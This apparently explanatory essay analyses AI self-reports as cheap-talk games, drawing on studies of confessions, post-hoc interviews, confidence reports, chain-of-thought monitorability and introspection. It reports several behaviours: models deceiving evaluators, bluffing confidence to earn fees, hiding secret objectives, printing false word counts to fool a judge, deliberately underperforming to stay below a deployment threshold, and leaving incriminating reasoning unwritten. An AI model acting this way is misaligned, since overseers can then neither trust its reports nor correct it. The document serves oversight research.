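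If the model can also decline to answer, and overseers pass any model that does, a flawed model gets 10 by declining, with no lie to detect. A sound model gets 10 whether it answers or declines. As in Game 2, only the type with something to hide gains from declining, so overseers should treat a refusal as an admission of a flaw. That inference fails if training has taught sound models to decline questions about themselves, because flawed models that decline then look like sound ones.

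Overseers could also reward models for admitting flaws. At a detection rate of 0.2, a reward of more than 2 makes a flawed model better off telling the truth than lying. But a reward of more than 10 would lead sound models to confess to flaws they don't have.

### Overseers who cannot promise to ignore the answer

Suppose instead that the report affects neither the model's reward nor any decision. The flawed model then gets the same payoff whatever it says, so any preference for honesty, even one worth only 0.1, is enough to make it tell the truth. Once overseers start to withdraw models that admit flaws, lying again has a payoff 2 higher than telling the truth if the detection rate is 0.2, and a preference worth 0.1 is too small to make the model tell the truth.

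Overseers therefore have a reason to promise that nothing will follow from an admission. But they face the same difficulty as a receiver who can't commit to stop asking. After they read "I am flawed", they want to withdraw the model or question it further, so something has to bind them to the promise. For example, they might receive only totals, and learn that 8 per cent of models admitted a flaw but not which ones. Even totals may lead them to change the next round of training, which would matter to a model that wants to keep its present behaviour.

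Overseers have a second commitment problem, which concerns the checks. If a detection rate of 0.3 makes every flawed model confess, checks on models that claim to be sound never find anything, and overseers will be tempted to skip them to save money. Suppose that one model in ten is flawed, that a check always exposes a lie, and that finding a hidden flaw is worth 50 times the cost of a check. Checking is then worth its cost only if at least 2 per cent of claims to be sound are false. Among 1,000 models, in equilibrium, about 18 of the 100 flawed ones lie, which is just enough to meet that threshold, and overseers check exactly a quarter of the claims. To get all 100 to confess, overseers would have to commit to checks that cost more than their findings are worth.

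### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a channel that the developer rewards separately from the model's answer. After the model answers a user, a system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or hard judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get a second reward for admitting it.

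OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. Those cases include compliant answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. If the model had misbehaved half the time, for instance, it would have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

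One experiment tested whether a model that learned to fool the judge of its answers would also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weaker model that counted badly judged the answers. The trained model learned to deceive this judge by printing a false word count after each sentence. An equally weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the trained model admitted nearly every failure.

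*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares success rates to explain why training can favour cheating on a task but honesty in the confession. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task passes with probability 0.1 and a cheat passes with probability 0.5. Training then favours the cheat. If a denial would fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge usually should accept it, because a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

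The argument depends on how often the judge accepts a false denial. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that the claim "this is fine" can be as hard to verify as the original work. If the judge accepts such a denial 95 per cent of the time and a true confession 90 per cent of the time, training favours the denial. The fault in the word-count experiment was easy to demonstrate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with faults that neither the judge nor a human could find.

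In a later and somewhat improved training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model much more likely to say that its misbehaviour broke an instruction, and made little difference when the model had behaved well. But in one evaluation, where the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50 per cent, more of the confessions failed to identify the misconduct after training. In most of these cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They still matter, because an overseer can check the wrong answers without the confession but would need it to learn the motive.

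The separate reward addresses step 4 of the procedure but not step 3. OpenAI values confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, in training and after release, so people will act on them. This gives a model a reason not to confess if it foresees that developers will respond by closing a loophole that earns it reward, but not if it responds only to the reward in each episode. The reported experiments don't vary what overseers do with the confessions.

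The confession also comes from the same network as the answer. Barak and colleagues expect this to help, since the confessing model can draw on internal states that an outside monitor has no access to. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts an honest persona in a small add-on to the network. The add-on is off while the model does its main work, so training the persona cannot change that work.

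### Questions after the event

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, gave four models a choice much like the one in the worked example. The prompt told each model that it was misaligned and that another model would evaluate it. Confessing earned 5 points if the evaluator approved the model and 0 otherwise. Deceiving earned 15 points with approval and lost 10 without it. If the evaluator approves every confession and rejects a deceiver with probability p, deceiving has the higher expected score when 15 − 25p exceeds 5, which happens when p is below 0.4.

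All four models deceived the evaluator in every trial, whether or not they were instructed to, and three always succeeded. The payoffs favoured deception because evaluators so rarely detected it. The result is weaker evidence of the models' own inclinations, because the prompt described them as skilled liars. It also forbade them to reveal whether they were confessing or deceiving until the evaluator had decided, so a model that confessed could have been disobeying an instruction.

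In a second game, a model advised a tourist who wanted authentic food but earned a commission only from a more commercial restaurant. Some prompts told it to win the commission by lying if necessary. Afterwards, Pham asked each model whether it had tried to mislead the tourist. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always said they had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had not, although it was among the most successful at steering the tourist to the wrong restaurant. Nothing depended on these answers, so a slight preference for honesty should have produced an admission. The denial may have been a habit, or the model may not have counted its sales talk as misleading. Pham asked the questions to check whether the models' written reasoning was authentic, but the answers are also self-reports, so they can't settle that on their own.

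Training can change a model's self-reports without changing what the model gains from them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models longer tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told them to keep it confidential. When asked, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and it falsely admitted one at most 1 per cent of the time when it had none. On a scale that combines missed and false admissions, where 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0.

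Details were harder to obtain. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the secret objective, depending on the task. Li and colleagues recovered more by starting with a multiple-choice question and asking open-ended ones later, because the model tended to stand by its first honest answer. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. The fine-tuned model was no less likely to carry out the secret objective, so the training had changed only what it reported. The objectives also came from the prompt, where the model could read them. The results therefore don't show whether the same training would make a model report an aim it had acquired on its own.

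### Confidence that earns a fee

A statement of confidence is a self-report that people act on immediately. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent a fee to try it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed, and reports high or low confidence. Some agents are always honest, while strategic ones maximise their fees over two periods. The user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it.

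Honest reporting by the strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If every agent were honest, the user would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence in a hard task, collect the fee and keep the user's trust. As with the checks in the worked example, strategic agents have a reason to be honest only if a failure would make the user suspicious, and it would not if she believed every agent was honest.

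How far the agent exaggerates depends on what a failure costs it. Suppose that a failure would end the user's trust but a success would preserve it. Let δ be the weight on the current fee, 1 − δ the weight on the next one, and ρ the chance of success on a hard task. A bluff gains the current fee and loses the next one with probability 1 − ρ, so strategic agents always bluff if

δ > (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

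Below this threshold they bluff some of the time. If the user's trust would survive a failure, they always bluff, however much they care about the future. Some equilibria also contain false modesty, because a rejected agent produces no evidence of failure. These equilibria exist only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that ignorance could not explain a false report. They tested 25 combinations of user beliefs and four values of δ. The model claimed high confidence in 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. It bluffed less than the equilibrium predicts, mainly because it misjudged the user. On average, it estimated a 68 per cent chance that she would accept a confident report when she was certain to accept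 it. In 95 per cent of cases, it chose the report with the highest expected payoff according to its own stated estimates.

A further experiment used multiple-choice mathematics questions and let the model estimate its own chances.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
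| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row shows that the game also made the reports less informative, so a user could not fully correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, given the reporting behaviour in the first experiment, a trusting user would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain from honest delegation, and that 71 per cent of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the model exaggerated. The first column shows that the model was already overconfident when nothing depended on its answer, so not every false report is strategic.

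### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The more control a model has over this text, the more the text resembles an ordinary cheap-talk message. A model that can't shape its reasoning can't use it to mislead, so a monitor can treat the text as evidence of what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* made this argument about earlier models. According to the trade outlet Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

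Astra's documentation also reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. An extract from the documentation in *Astra is hard to monitor* defines this to mean that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model could evade monitors under adversarial conditions, largely in tests that told it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent text, and reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

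Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its computation without writing it down. Several worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take the design further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Training can put pressure on this channel as well. Barak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as free of any pressure except its usefulness for the task. That holds only if the graders that set rewards don't read it, and in some of the training of recent OpenAI models they did so by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's account of the consequences. Keeping graders away from the reasoning may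 still not be enough. If a monitor stops misconduct during training whenever the chain of thought reveals it, only misconduct that the chain of thought leaves out can earn a reward, so training would favour omission even if no grader read the text.

An empty record may therefore mean that the model did nothing wrong or that it left the incriminating step unwritten. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints to the answer planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which predates Astra, monitors did better when they could ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. Confessions may also remain useful if reasoning stops being readable, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered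 without any chain of thought.

### What a model can know about itself

Cheap-talk theory assumes that the sender knows its type. This assumption is doubtful for many self-reports, and no incentive can make a model reveal information it doesn't have.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24. Asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave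 0.35. The models mostly described how AI assistants behave in general rather than how they themselves behaved.

When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower on average than a generic AI agent's. Overseers could correct for this bias but would gain little, because with a correlation of 0.04 the self-reports contain almost no useful information.

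Blandfort and Pawar also tried a form of question that let a model admit to a behaviour without any single answer giving it away. If models had been hiding what they knew, these questions should have revealed some of it, but they didn't. This suggests that the models did not know how they behaved, though Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully rule out strategic misreporting. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour improved its predictions of the behaviours in question, but it also changed those behaviours, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

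Studies of internal states offer more support for self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and comes from inside the model and not from reading its own output. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. In his experiments, Claude models sometimes noticed when he added a pattern representing a concept to their internal activity.

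Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute what such success shows. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, leaving its internal activity otherwise untouched. Four openly available models often reported these as internal interventions too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The researchers also re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well, so success on these tests doesn't require access to that activity. The researchers could not run Lindsey's experiment on the models he used, which are unavailable outside Anthropic.

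*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists further results on both sides, and the survey of agentic models calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Most of the disagreement is about internal states and general tendencies, while confessions and interviews are often about something easier.

| Subject of the report | Can the model know it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in its prompt | yes | near-perfect admissions after training (Li and colleagues) |
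| What it did in its last answer | usually | missed confessions mostly due to confusion (OpenAI) |
| Why it did it | doubtful | reasoning often omits hints that the model used (*Agentic Large Language Models*) |
| How it behaves across many situations | hardly | correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour (Blandfort and Pawar) |

For the last two rows, overseers should ask the model the same question about AI models in general before interpreting its answer about itself. If the two answers match, the self-report gives no information about that particular model.

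### Habits, payoffs and selection

Even a model that knows the fact may choose its words without considering any payoff. GPT-4.1 learned to admit secret objectives from exchanges about school-level questions, which gave it no new reason to reveal a secret. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models gave nearly the same denial in every situation. In cheap-talk terms, this is babbling, but it doesn't show that the models worked out that babbling was their best reply.

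The payoffs are guesses as well. Nobody knows what passing as sound is worth to a model, or whether it is worth anything. Overseers can still work out how much the required detection rate depends on the guess. In the worked example, only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters. If the gain is 10 and the loss is between 20 and 80, the detection rate needed to make honesty the better choice is between 0.125 and 0.5. A rate above 0.5 would be enough for any loss in that range, while a rate of 0.2 would be enough only if the loss exceeded 50.

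The theory can still apply without a calculating sender, for the same reason that the secret handshake can spread through a population that never plans. Training tries out many responses and strengthens those that earn more, so it selects among policies for reporting. In a standard simplified model of selection, the replicator equation, the share x of responses that lie changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ,

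where Δ is the reward for lying minus the reward for the truth. Suppose that the payoffs of the worked example are training rewards and that the model starts by lying once in 1,000 responses. At a detection rate of 0.2, Δ is 2 and lying eventually takes over. At 0.3, Δ is −2 and it dies out. These are the verdicts that a calculating sender would reach.

The two accounts differ when the report has no consequences. A sender that chooses its message needs only a slight preference for honesty to tell the truth. Under selection, Δ is zero, so x stays where it was, and a model that began by denying its misconduct nine times in ten will keep doing so. This would explain a false denial in an interview where nothing was at stake. It is also a reason to reward honest confessions instead of just leaving them unpunished.

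Selection also works only through consequences that reach the training process. If overseers withdraw a model after it confesses, but no later training uses that outcome, the withdrawal doesn't teach the model to lie. The prospect of withdrawal matters only to a model that anticipates it and cares about it. However, models may already have a mechanism for withholding reports. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity without changing the visible text, and identified components that influence whether the model reports the alteration. If noticing something and reporting it are separate steps, training can change whether a model reports something without changing whether it notices it.

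To find out which account fits a given channel, overseers can hold the model's information constant and vary the consequences of its answer. Arghal and colleagues held the information constant by telling the model its chance of success. To test confessions, overseers could use violations that are plain in the model's own transcript. They could tell the model in some runs that nobody will act on its report, and in others that an admission will lead to the model's withdrawal. If its answers change, overseers should analyse the channel as a game. If they don't, the answers are closer to instrument readings, and overseers can estimate the error rate from cases where they already know the truth.
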